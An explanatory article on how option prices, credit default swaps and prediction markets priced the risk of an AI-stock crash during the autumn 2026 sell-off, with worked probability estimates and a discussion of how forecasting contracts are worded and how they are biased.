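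Three weeks later the same measure was at its lowest since mid-2024. Cboe's *Week of 8/10/2026* (2026) describes investors selling their protection to buy calls as share prices climbed. Some people were still buying puts with very low strikes. Cboe's *Week of 8/17/2026* (2026) suggests they were taking advantage of low prices and had no particular trigger in mind.

Options on Nvidia were also cheap that month. Before its August results, they implied a move of 5.4 percent the next day, while the average move after the previous 12 reports was 7.4 percent. Wealth Professional's *Options traders brace for US$280 billion Nvidia swing* cites Reuters interviews with two specialists who disagreed about whether the options were too cheap. Matt Amberson, whose firm supplied the figures, saw "some complacency". Chris Murphy, a strategist at the trading firm Susquehanna, said Nvidia's shares had repeatedly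 moved less than options implied over the previous two years, which would justify the lower price.

Anyone who used skew to time a sale would have done badly. Skew was high in July, before a rally, and very low in August, three months before the worst falls. The high put prices of 1986 and 1987 also came too early to be much help.

### What prices implied at the October record

The S&P 500 set its record close on 6 October 2026. Traders Magazine's *VOL REPORT* (2026) of 19 October, written by Cboe's analysts, reports that the VIX rose 5 points to 20 in the week after 9 October, so it was at about 15 three days after the record.

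The formula that put the chance of a pandemic crash at no more than about 1 percent in February 2020 gives a similar limit here. At a VIX of 15, the risk-neutral probability that the S&P 500 would fall by 30 percent within 30 days was at most 1.6 percent. If ordinary movements had a volatility of 12 percent, they accounted for 64 percent of the variance implied by the VIX (0.12² / 0.15²), and the rest allows for a crash probability of about 0.6 percent.

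A 0.6 percent chance each month adds up to about 7 percent over a year. A fund manager who put the chance of such a sudden crash within the year at one in five should have considered index puts a bargain. But the VIX covers only sudden falls in the next month. A manager who expected a slow decline like the one from 2000 to 2002, or a crash in 2028, could have thought a VIX of 15 was correct.

Lenders were charging much more for AI risk. Reuters reported on 15 October, using S&P Global Market Intelligence and LSEG data, that five-year default insurance on CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, cost more than 1,100 basis points. Insurance on Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, had reached a record 288 basis points.

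| | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt | Implied chance of default in a year | Implied chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $1.1 million | 18% | 60% |
| Oracle | $288,000 | 4.8% | 21% |

These probabilities assume that lenders would recover 40 percent of their money, and they include the insurers' premium. The real chances were probably much lower, particularly for Oracle. But the premium alone can't easily explain why the two companies' fees differed so much, or why Oracle's was at a record.

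The fees kept rising that month. The Wall Street Journal, using figures from the bond-data company Solve, found that default insurance on Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had reached its highest price since 2021, with Oracle's up by more than a percentage point. One of Solve's founders said there were "no exceptions", which suggests concern about the whole sector, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*.

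Some of the demand came from people who were not expecting a crash. An adviser told the Journal that some investors had made so much money on technology shares that they now cared more about keeping it than about making more. Trading in CoreWeave puts hit a record in October. Some of the contracts that attracted attention ran until 2028 and had a strike price of $35. The shares cost about $55 at the time, so these puts would pay out only if the shares lost more than a third of their value.

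In 1929, lenders charged share buyers high rates while the public overpaid for closed-end funds. There was a similar contrast in October 2026. High fees for the weaker AI companies also made this boom different from the periods before banking crises, when Krishnamurthy and Muir found that credit was cheap.

A year earlier, markets had charged very little for risk in general. Shah's *Edison explains*, a note for the research firm Edison, says that credit spreads were historically low in autumn 2025 despite unusual uncertainty. By the time of the sell-off, SpaceX had to offer investors far more. On 20 November it raised the yield on a $32 billion debt sale to 8.3 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026). That was a spread of roughly 3.4 percentage points over ten-year American government bonds, which yielded 4.93 percent that day.

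### What investors and officials believed

The October VIX hardly reflected investors' stated worries. A year earlier, more than half of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey already thought there was an AI bubble. The proportion naming an AI bubble as the top tail risk rose from 23 to 34 percent between October and November 2026, as prices fell, so part of that worry was a reaction to the fall.

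The survey and the VIX can still both be accurate, since managers can name a risk without thinking it likely. Answering a survey is also free, while holding puts costs money every month and can lose a manager clients if the market keeps rising.

Central banks had been warning about share prices for more than a year. In autumn 2025 the Bank of England judged that share prices were, on some measures, "comparable to the peak of the dot com bubble". Shah illustrates this with the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average earnings over the past ten years to smooth out good and bad years. The ratio for American shares was 39.56, compared with 44 at the peak of the dot-com boom and a historical average of 17.

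The S&P 500 also cost 25 times the next year's expected earnings, an earnings yield of 4 percent, which was about the yield on a ten-year US government bond at the time. Shareholders were therefore relying on earnings growth for nearly all of their extra return for taking risk. If the growth came, that extra return could still prove adequate.

In 2026 the IMF and the ECB worried that share prices depended on very optimistic forecasts of AI profits. The Bank of Canada noted that technology companies' share of the S&P 500 was close to its dot-com peak, and warned that a correction in a few of them would sharply lower the whole index.

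None of these institutions gave a date or a probability. Because they are responsible for financial stability, they have good reason to warn about a serious but unlikely danger, and they lose no money if it never comes. Their warnings are good evidence that prices left little room for disappointment, but weaker evidence that option traders misjudged the risk over the next month.

### How protection became expensive

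The table follows the VIX through the sell-off. The last two columns come from the rules of thumb above.

| Date in 2026 | VIX | Typical move over 30 days | Rough cost of a one-month put at the current index level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | about 15 | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| 16 October | 20 | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 4 November | 16.61 | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 November | 28.18 | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 20 November | 35.89 | 10.3% | 4.1% |
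| 27 November | 23.81 | 6.8% | 2.7% |

Cboe's analysts attributed the rise in mid-October mainly to demand for puts that pay out in a large fall. A week later they reported that worry about AI had raised the price of options on technology shares, according to a Traders Magazine summary of 26 October. On 30 October the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of Nasdaq-listed shares, fell 2.9 percent to 25,437.

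Investors had other concerns besides AI. On 2 November, the day before the American midterm elections, Globes' *וול סטריט נערכת לשבוע נפיץ* (2026) linked the rising cost of insurance to both the elections and the fall in technology shares. The VIX fell back to 16.61 after the elections.

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The VIX rose 70 percent that day, from 16.61 to 28.18 (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*). Protection against a fall had been cheap the evening before, even though the next day was one of the worst of the year. Investors then rushed to buy it, and *Wall Street Just Set a Record That Could Signal Trouble* (Duprey, 2026) reports record demand in a single session.

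By 17 November the worry had spread beyond technology. Implied volatility was rising faster for the S&P 500 than for the Nasdaq-100, though from a lower level. Nvidia was about to report earnings again, and its options now implied a share-price move of more than 7 percent, the largest in almost two years. EconoTimes' *VIX Climbs to 27.7 as S&P 500 Options Signal Wider Market Concern* (2026) takes these details from CNBC. CNBC also quoted an options analyst who thought traders were still showing little fear.

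Three days later the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent to 6,910, more than 10 percent below its record. The main index of chip shares lost 10.7 percent that day, while most shares outside technology rose, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by NPR. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) cites a UPI report that the Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20 percent below its peak. The VIX passed 30 around midday for the first time since March (Reuters, via EconoTimes' *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks*, 2026). It closed at 35.89.

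By then, traders had already priced in the possibility of a fall this large. The VIX had closed at about 28.4 the evening before, which implies a typical daily move of 1.8 percent, and the S&P 500 fell by about twice that.

### Was the fall larger than options had implied?

The S&P 500's fall was unusual but well within the range that option prices had implied. The table compares the autumn falls with the typical move that options implied over the same length of time. The last column uses logarithms, so that a fall and the rise that reverses it count as the same size.

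| | Fall | Typical move | Size of the fall in typical moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 6 October to 20 November | just over 10%, or somewhat more | 5.3% | 2 or more |
| Nasdaq Composite, October record to 20 November | about 18% | 9% | about 2.2 |
| Chip shares, October and November | about 25% | 17% | about 1.7 |
| Nvidia, 6 October to 20 November | 48% | 15–21% | 3 to 4 |

Only the S&P 500 row uses option prices from the time of the record. The Nasdaq row uses July's implied volatility of about 26 percent for the Nasdaq-100. The other two rows use the Nvidia options that Entropic Thoughts examined in January, and the row for chip shares uses the lower of the two volatilities. The one-quarter loss in the chip index comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

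If returns followed a bell curve, a VIX of 15 implied a 4 or 5 percent chance that the S&P 500 would close at least 10 percent below its record at some point in those 45 days. Low-strike puts cost more than a bell curve implies, so the risk-neutral probability was probably somewhat higher. Removing the risk premium would lower it.

That is close to how often such falls have happened in the past. Lichtenberg quotes a trading executive at Morgan Stanley who counted 15 corrections from record highs since 1983, five of which became bear markets (usually defined as falls of at least 20 percent). Fifteen in almost 44 years is about one every three years, or about a 4 percent chance in any 45 days. At the October record, investors were paying about the usual price for protection against a correction, with no obvious extra charge for AI risk.

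A correction a few weeks later is weak evidence that the usual price was too low. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of a correction at 15 percent for every 45-day period, while option prices implied 5 percent. The correction was three times as likely if the sceptic was right. But the S&P 500 had not had a correction since March 2025, and the sceptic's figure also applied to the eight periods of the previous year. The chance of no correction in those eight periods was 66 percent on the market's figure and 27 percent on the sceptic's. Over all nine periods, the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1.

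Nvidia's fall was much harder to reconcile with its option prices. On a bell curve, a fall of three typical moves or more has a chance of about one in 700. Extreme moves in share prices are more common than a bell curve predicts, though, and some of the news concerned Nvidia alone. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after a scandal, and eight days later there were reports that a regulator was examining the company's accounts. Option traders could not have foreseen either event in detail, but they could have allowed for more bad surprises in general. The low option prices in August suggest that they were allowing for fewer.

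The causes of the wider sell-off were also mixed. The Associated Press pointed to doubts about AI companies' valuations and spending, and to election wins by candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres. Reuters added higher borrowing costs. An option price in October covered all of these risks together, so even a clearly wrong price would not show which risk investors had misjudged.

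The order of events is better evidence than the size of the fall. Default insurance on AI borrowers was at or near record prices by mid-October, three weeks before what was then the Nasdaq's worst day of the autumn. The VIX was still falling back below 17 the day before that drop. Investors would have had some warning from Oracle's credit default swaps but almost none from the VIX. This is only one episode, so the order could be a coincidence, and heavy borrowing by AI companies would have pushed up the price of this insurance even without fear of a crash.

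### Protection after the sell-off

By 27 November the VIX had dropped by a third in a week, to 23.81. Traders Magazine reported on 30 November that Cboe attributed most of the 12-point decline to the rally in the S&P 500. The drop therefore did not necessarily mean that investors had stopped wanting puts.

A rally lowers the VIX almost mechanically. Suppose that options with a strike of 6,900 imply a volatility of 30 percent and options with a strike of 7,300 imply 25 percent. If the index rises from 6,900 to 7,300, the reading from the options nearest to its level falls from about 30 to about 25, even though the implied volatility at each strike has not changed. At almost 24, the VIX was still well above its level before 5 November.

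Hedge funds were meanwhile buying options that run further into the future. Bloomberg reported this in early December, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds build long-dated volatility bets amid AI market uncertainty*, and Nvidia was a particular focus. Short-dated options had become expensive compared with long-dated ones, which made later months look cheap. If three-month options imply a volatility of 30 percent and one-year options imply 25 percent, the last nine months of the year must have an implied volatility of

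√[(0.25² × 1 − 0.30² × 0.25) / 0.75] = 0.23

or 23 percent. A fund that expects the later months to be rougher than that can buy the long options and sell the short ones. It would profit from large swings in either direction, so such purchases are a bet on turbulence in 2027 and not necessarily on a crash.

Hedgeweek gives another reason why long-dated Nvidia options were cheap. Banks sell savers structured products that typically pay a high income unless a share falls a long way. In effect, the savers sell the bank a put, perhaps without realising that they are providing insurance against an AI crash. This leaves the bank with more long-dated options than it wants, so it sells similar ones to reduce its risk, which pushes their price down. The price of insuring Nvidia's shares over several years therefore depends partly on how much savers want the extra income.

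## How can a forecaster estimate the chance of an AI crash?

A forecaster first has to decide exactly what would count as a crash, a step that caused problems for several public forecasts of an AI crash. They can then start from the probability that option prices imply, remove the risk premium, compare the result with how often earlier booms crashed, and adjust the estimate only for a reason they can state.

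### A worked estimate

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a basket of AI shares will close 40 percent or more below today's price on at least one day in the next 12 months. The inputs in this example are invented, though some are close to figures from earlier studies.

1. Start from option prices. Options on the basket imply a volatility of 40 percent a year. This gives a risk-neutral probability of about 12 percent that the basket ends the year at least 40 percent lower.
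2. Remove the risk premium. In Martin and Shi's data, large companies' shares fell by 20 or 30 percent over a year about 0.6 times as often as risk-neutral probabilities implied. That lowers the 12 percent to 7.2.
3. Match the event. The 12 percent concerned only the last day, and a price is roughly twice as likely to touch a low level at some point as to end below it. The estimate becomes 14.4 percent.
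4. Compare with base rates. Greenwood and colleagues found that 20 percent of American industries crashed after a moderate run-up and 53 percent after a large one. Spread over two years, those figures are 11 and 31 percent a year. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of boom AI is might use 20 percent. Option traders know this history too, so the base rate gets a weight of only 30 percent: 0.7 × 14.4 + 0.3 × 20 = 16.1 percent.
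5. Adjust for a stated reason. The forecaster believes that lenders to AI companies have noticed a danger that option traders have missed, and thinks such a gap is 1.5 times as likely to appear before a crash as at other times. The odds rise from 0.192 to 0.287, which is a probability of 22 percent.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Estimate before the stated reason | Final estimate |
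|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 22% |
| Options imply 8%, not 12% | 13% | 18% |
| Options imply 18% | 21% | 29% |
| Forecaster forgets to remove the risk premium | 23% | 31% |
| Base rate is 11% | 13% | 19% |
| Base rate is 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Only the year-end price counts (which also halves the base rate) | 8% | 12% |
| Stated reason is worth a factor of 3, not 1.5 | 16% | 37% |

The stated reason can change the estimate the most, but it usually has the least evidence. A careful forecaster would therefore publish both numbers, 16 and 22 percent, so that readers who don't accept the reason can ignore it. The reason must also be something prices don't already reflect. For example, the fact that AI companies are financing each other would not qualify, because the IMF has published the figures.

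The base rate is probably a little too high for this event, because Greenwood and colleagues measured falls from an industry's later peak rather than from its price at the time of the warning.

### One year and five years

If the yearly chance of a crash is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one crash in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If the chance of a crash is 10 percent each year, the chance of at least one crash in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. An option trader who prices in a 10 percent chance for next year and a sceptic who sees a 41 percent chance by 2031 may therefore agree about the yearly risk.

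The reverse conversion is p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), so an 80 percent chance within five years implies about 27.5 percent a year. That conflicts with the trader's 10 percent only if the risk is the same every year. A modest one-year price can be consistent with a large long-run risk if the risk rises after the first year. For example, a 10 percent chance in the first year and 31 percent in each of the next four give a five-year chance of about 80 percent.

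A constant rate is a poor assumption when companies are borrowing more each year. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a crash rises from 2 percent to 4, 8, 12 and 16 percent, which makes the five-year chance 36 percent. A forecaster who extended the first year's 2 percent would estimate a five-year chance of 10 percent. One who spread the 36 percent evenly over the five years would estimate 8.5 percent for the first year, more than four times the actual 2 percent.

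Uncertainty about the yearly chance of a crash lowers the estimated chance over several years. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 2 percent every year or 18 percent every year. The average for the first year is 10 percent, but the five-year chance is 36 percent, compared with 41 percent if the yearly chance were known to be 10 percent. It is lower because each year without a crash makes the 2 percent rate more likely.

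Forecasts with several end dates show whether people think the risk is building. If someone gives a crash a 7 percent chance within one year and an 18 percent chance within two, those forecasts imply a 12 percent chance in the second year if the first passes without a crash, since (0.18 − 0.07) / 0.93 ≈ 0.12.

The same calculation can expose prices that traders have given little thought. Users of Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, traded a set of such dates in *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* In the second quarter of 2026, the odds were 10 percent by the end of September, 20 percent by the end of December, and 22 percent by the following March. These odds imply an 11 percent risk in the last quarter of 2026 and 2.5 percent in the next quarter. It is hard to see why the risk would fall so sharply at New Year, so traders probably set at least one of the prices carelessly.

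### What the Polymarket contract covered

Prediction markets are exchanges for contracts that pay $1 if a named event happens, so a price of 6 cents suggests a 6 percent chance. On 10 October 2026, a contract on the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year was priced at 6 cents on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) equated that price with a 94 percent chance that "the AI trade holds through December".

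Polymarket's contract *AI bubble burst by...?* pays buyers only if at least three of six events happen within 90 days. One of them concerns the rental price of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reported that traders on another exchange put that price at about $2.75 an hour in August.

| Condition | Position by early December 2026 |
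|---|---|
| Nvidia closes 50% below its all-time high | Narrowly missed: half the record close is $119.62, and the November low was $124.50 |
| A large fund of chip shares closes 40% below its all-time high | Chip shares lost about a quarter over October and November, and had been lower before the late-November rally |
| OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy | No |
| Another company acquires OpenAI | No |
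| H100 rental falls to $1 an hour or less for five days | Far off in August |
| TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its all-time high | Super Micro was already there when the contract opened |

Nvidia lost almost half its value within six weeks of the contract being priced at 6 percent, but that fall alone would not have triggered a payout. Most people who heard "a 6 percent chance the AI bubble bursts" would probably have counted it as the bubble bursting.

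The wording is also open to dispute. Super Micro, a server maker, peaked at about $119 in March 2024 and was trading below $40 when the contract opened on 19 November 2025. The rules don't make clear whether that condition was met from the first day or requires a new fall. They also don't specify whether an all-time high means a closing price or the highest price during a day, which could matter because Nvidia came so close. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* gave the rules a C for clarity because they name several sources of evidence but no way to choose between them.

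Under the rules, the data company Silicon Data supplies only the H100 rental price. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026), an AI-generated summary with a longer analysis, wrongly said that the result depended on whether the company recognised an industry downturn.

A forecaster who uses only a list of American shares can miss a crash elsewhere. Armani reports that South Korea's main share index fell a record 33 percent in July 2026, led by the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung. A Korean investor could reasonably have said that the AI crash had already happened. An AI investment fund that had borrowed heavily lost 67 percent. The trading firm Jane Street, one of the fund's investors, told staff that it had lost $15 billion that month and that its short-dated puts had helped little because the fall took several weeks.

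### Other definitions, other answers

A bet on revenue can fail to pay even if shares collapse. In 2025 a critic of the AI companies and an experienced trader, who post online as Remmelt and Marcus, bet $5,000 against $25,000 on an AI crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins if at least two of three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
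- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

None of these looked close to happening in December 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, according to Polymarket's notes on its contract. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, more than 4,000 times the revenue limit in the bet. Nvidia reported $39.1 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to April 2025, and that would have had to fall by 78 percent. Remmelt will almost certainly lose the bet, even though Nvidia's shares fell by almost half during the year.

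He had partly foreseen the problem. He thought a crash was most likely to hit investment in AI and that subscription revenue might mostly hold up, so the criteria were likely to miss the crash he expected. The two men chose those criteria because the figures would be easy to check.

The stakes break even if Remmelt's chance of winning is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7 percent. Remmelt put his chance at about 25 percent, which gave him an expected profit of $2,500. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4 percent, which gave Marcus an expected profit of $3,800. Both men would have expected to profit at any break-even probability between 4 and 25 percent, so the odds they agreed on show only that one man's estimate was higher and the other's was lower.

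Remmelt also saw the bet as a hedge, because he wanted the money most if AI companies were weak enough for campaigners to restrict them. Like the buyer of a put, he had a reason to accept worse odds than his beliefs justified. He had earlier offered strangers a one-year bet at 1 to 7, which breaks even at a 12.5 percent chance of winning, though he guessed the chance of some kind of AI crash that year was 40 percent. The amounts in that offer, $3,125 against $25,000, break even at 11.1 percent.

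Other forecasters defined a crash by its speed. The Manifold question with several dates requires a fund of the seven largest technology companies to lose 35 percent within ten trading days. The user who wrote it first proposed a smaller fall, but raised the threshold after a trader objected that a 20 percent fall would only undo about three months' gains. The same trader complained that real crashes take months. The dot-com crash supports this complaint. It would not have counted, because the Nasdaq fell about 27 percent in its worst ten trading days of 2000.

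Some forecasting questions depend on how the media explain a market fall. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, which stood at 25 percent that March, can resolve "yes" if the Nasdaq-100 falls 15 percent within three months and major financial media attribute the fall to an AI bubble bursting. The index was briefly more than 20 percent below its peak on 20 November, so a few journalists' choice of words could decide the outcome. A trader in Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* was nervous about betting against a crash for the same reason.

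The RAND Forecasting Initiative's proposed question *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) required a fall of at least 30 percent in companies "such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc.", but Anthropic had no public share price then. According to the proposal, a burst also might not be clear for 6 to 12 months. Such a delay makes any question with a fixed deadline hard to settle on time.

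Two contracts can also use the same word for different events. Econbrowser's *Betting on Recession 2026* describes contracts on a US recession from two exchanges. Kalshi required two consecutive quarters of shrinking output, while Polymarket also accepted a declaration by the committee that officially dates recessions.

### Why the price of an unlikely event can mislead

Nvidia's options implied that a 50 percent fall in its share price was much less likely than the 6 percent chance Polymarket gave its contract. With the share price near its record, the chance of it closing at half that level in the remaining 82 days was about 2 percent at the higher of the two volatilities its options had implied in January, and about 0.1 percent at the lower. The Polymarket contract required at least two other conditions besides Nvidia's fall, or three that did not involve Nvidia.

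Someone who trusted the 2 percent could have bet against the contract at 94 cents and expected to collect 98 cents on average, a gain of about 4 percent in 12 weeks. Few professionals would bother, because so little money was available. When CryptoSlate recorded the market on 16 June, it had about $15,000 of liquidity (offers waiting to be taken). Even a $15,000 bet at those odds would have had an expected profit of only about $640.

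The headline volume overstated the size of the market. Traders had exchanged $2.29 million of contracts by then, but that total counts every resale, and the contracts still open came to $85,000 among 235 traders. Orrery's *The market moved* showed a volume of only $2,500 on a day when the price rose 5.4 cents, to 22 cents.

There are bigger markets on a different question, the value of AI companies. Armani found that traders on Polymarket and Kalshi had exchanged $230 million of these contracts, but only $124,000 of contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and profit margin and Broadcom's AI revenue. Those figures would help show whether AI spending was paying off.

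The price of a contract with a deadline also tends to fall as the deadline approaches, even if the daily risk stays the same. The Polymarket contract cost 21.2 cents on 3 June, with 211 days left. At a constant daily risk, it would have fallen to 8.8 cents by 10 October. It actually fell to 6 cents, so most of the drop isn't evidence that traders had become more confident. At the same daily risk, a 6 percent chance over 82 days is equivalent to about 24 percent over a year, which is the figure to compare with a one-year estimate.

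Contracts with distant deadlines have another problem, because they tie up the trader's money. Suppose a contract costs x and the event's true probability is p. A sceptic pays 1 − x for the opposite side and expects to collect 1 − p after T years. This beats a safe return of r only if

(1 − p) / (1 − x) > (1 + r)ᵀ

Suppose an event has a 5 percent chance of happening within five years, and a safe investment returns 4 percent a year. Betting against the event is worthwhile only if a contract that pays $1 when it happens trades above 22 cents. A price of 20 cents could therefore last for years, although it is four times too high. With 82 days to go, the bet is worthwhile at any price above 5.8 cents. The problem disappears if the exchange pays a full market rate of interest on stakes.

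In a small example from Manifold, the market *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* was priced at 65 percent. A trader who put the odds at 15 percent or less commented that they couldn't leave their funds there for five years.

In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan found that equal trading fees on both sides leave the price equal to the true probability in a simple model, while fees on winnings generally do not. If a contract pays $1, a fee on winnings applies to 95 cents of profit for a winner who paid 5 cents, but to only 5 cents for a winner who paid 95. Even an equal fee costs buyers of cheap contracts a larger share of what they pay. If the exchange charges 1 cent, someone who pays 6 cents in total for a fair 5 percent chance loses 17 percent on average, while someone who pays 96 cents for a 95 percent chance loses 1 percent.

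### How accurate have such prices been?

Recent studies found that low-priced contracts tend to be overpriced. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached. But low-priced contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, and buyers of contracts below 10 cents had very large losses on average. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, after a pattern in horse-race betting.

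The bias grows as the deadline gets further away. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compared prices with outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that prices in every subject were too close to 50 percent when the deadline was far away. The study measured this with a slope, where 1 means accurate prices and anything higher means that traders were too cautious. For political contracts on Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the largest bets did not make prices more accurate. If the true log odds in a market were 1.5 times those implied by the price, a price of 10 percent would correspond to a true chance of 3.6 percent.

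Shrinking low prices in this way may not work in every market. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied contracts on daily maximum temperatures. Longshots were overpriced mainly at distant horizons, as in the other studies. In the last 12 hours, though, favourites were overpriced, and by nearly ten times as much. Simple recalibration brought no statistically significant improvement.

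Researchers can check thousands of weather contracts because they settle every day, but nobody can do that for the bursting of an AI bubble. The evidence suggests that Polymarket's 6 percent was more likely too high than too low for the narrow event in its rules. Nvidia's options gave a much lower figure, but the company's near miss is a reason not to trust that figure completely.

Prices can also change quickly for good reasons. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that on 13 October traders gave the S&P 500 a 72 percent chance of passing 8,000 in 2026, and on 20 November they gave it a 6 percent chance. The index had fallen a long way between those dates, so both prices may have been sensible. A forecaster who quotes such a price should give its date and terms.
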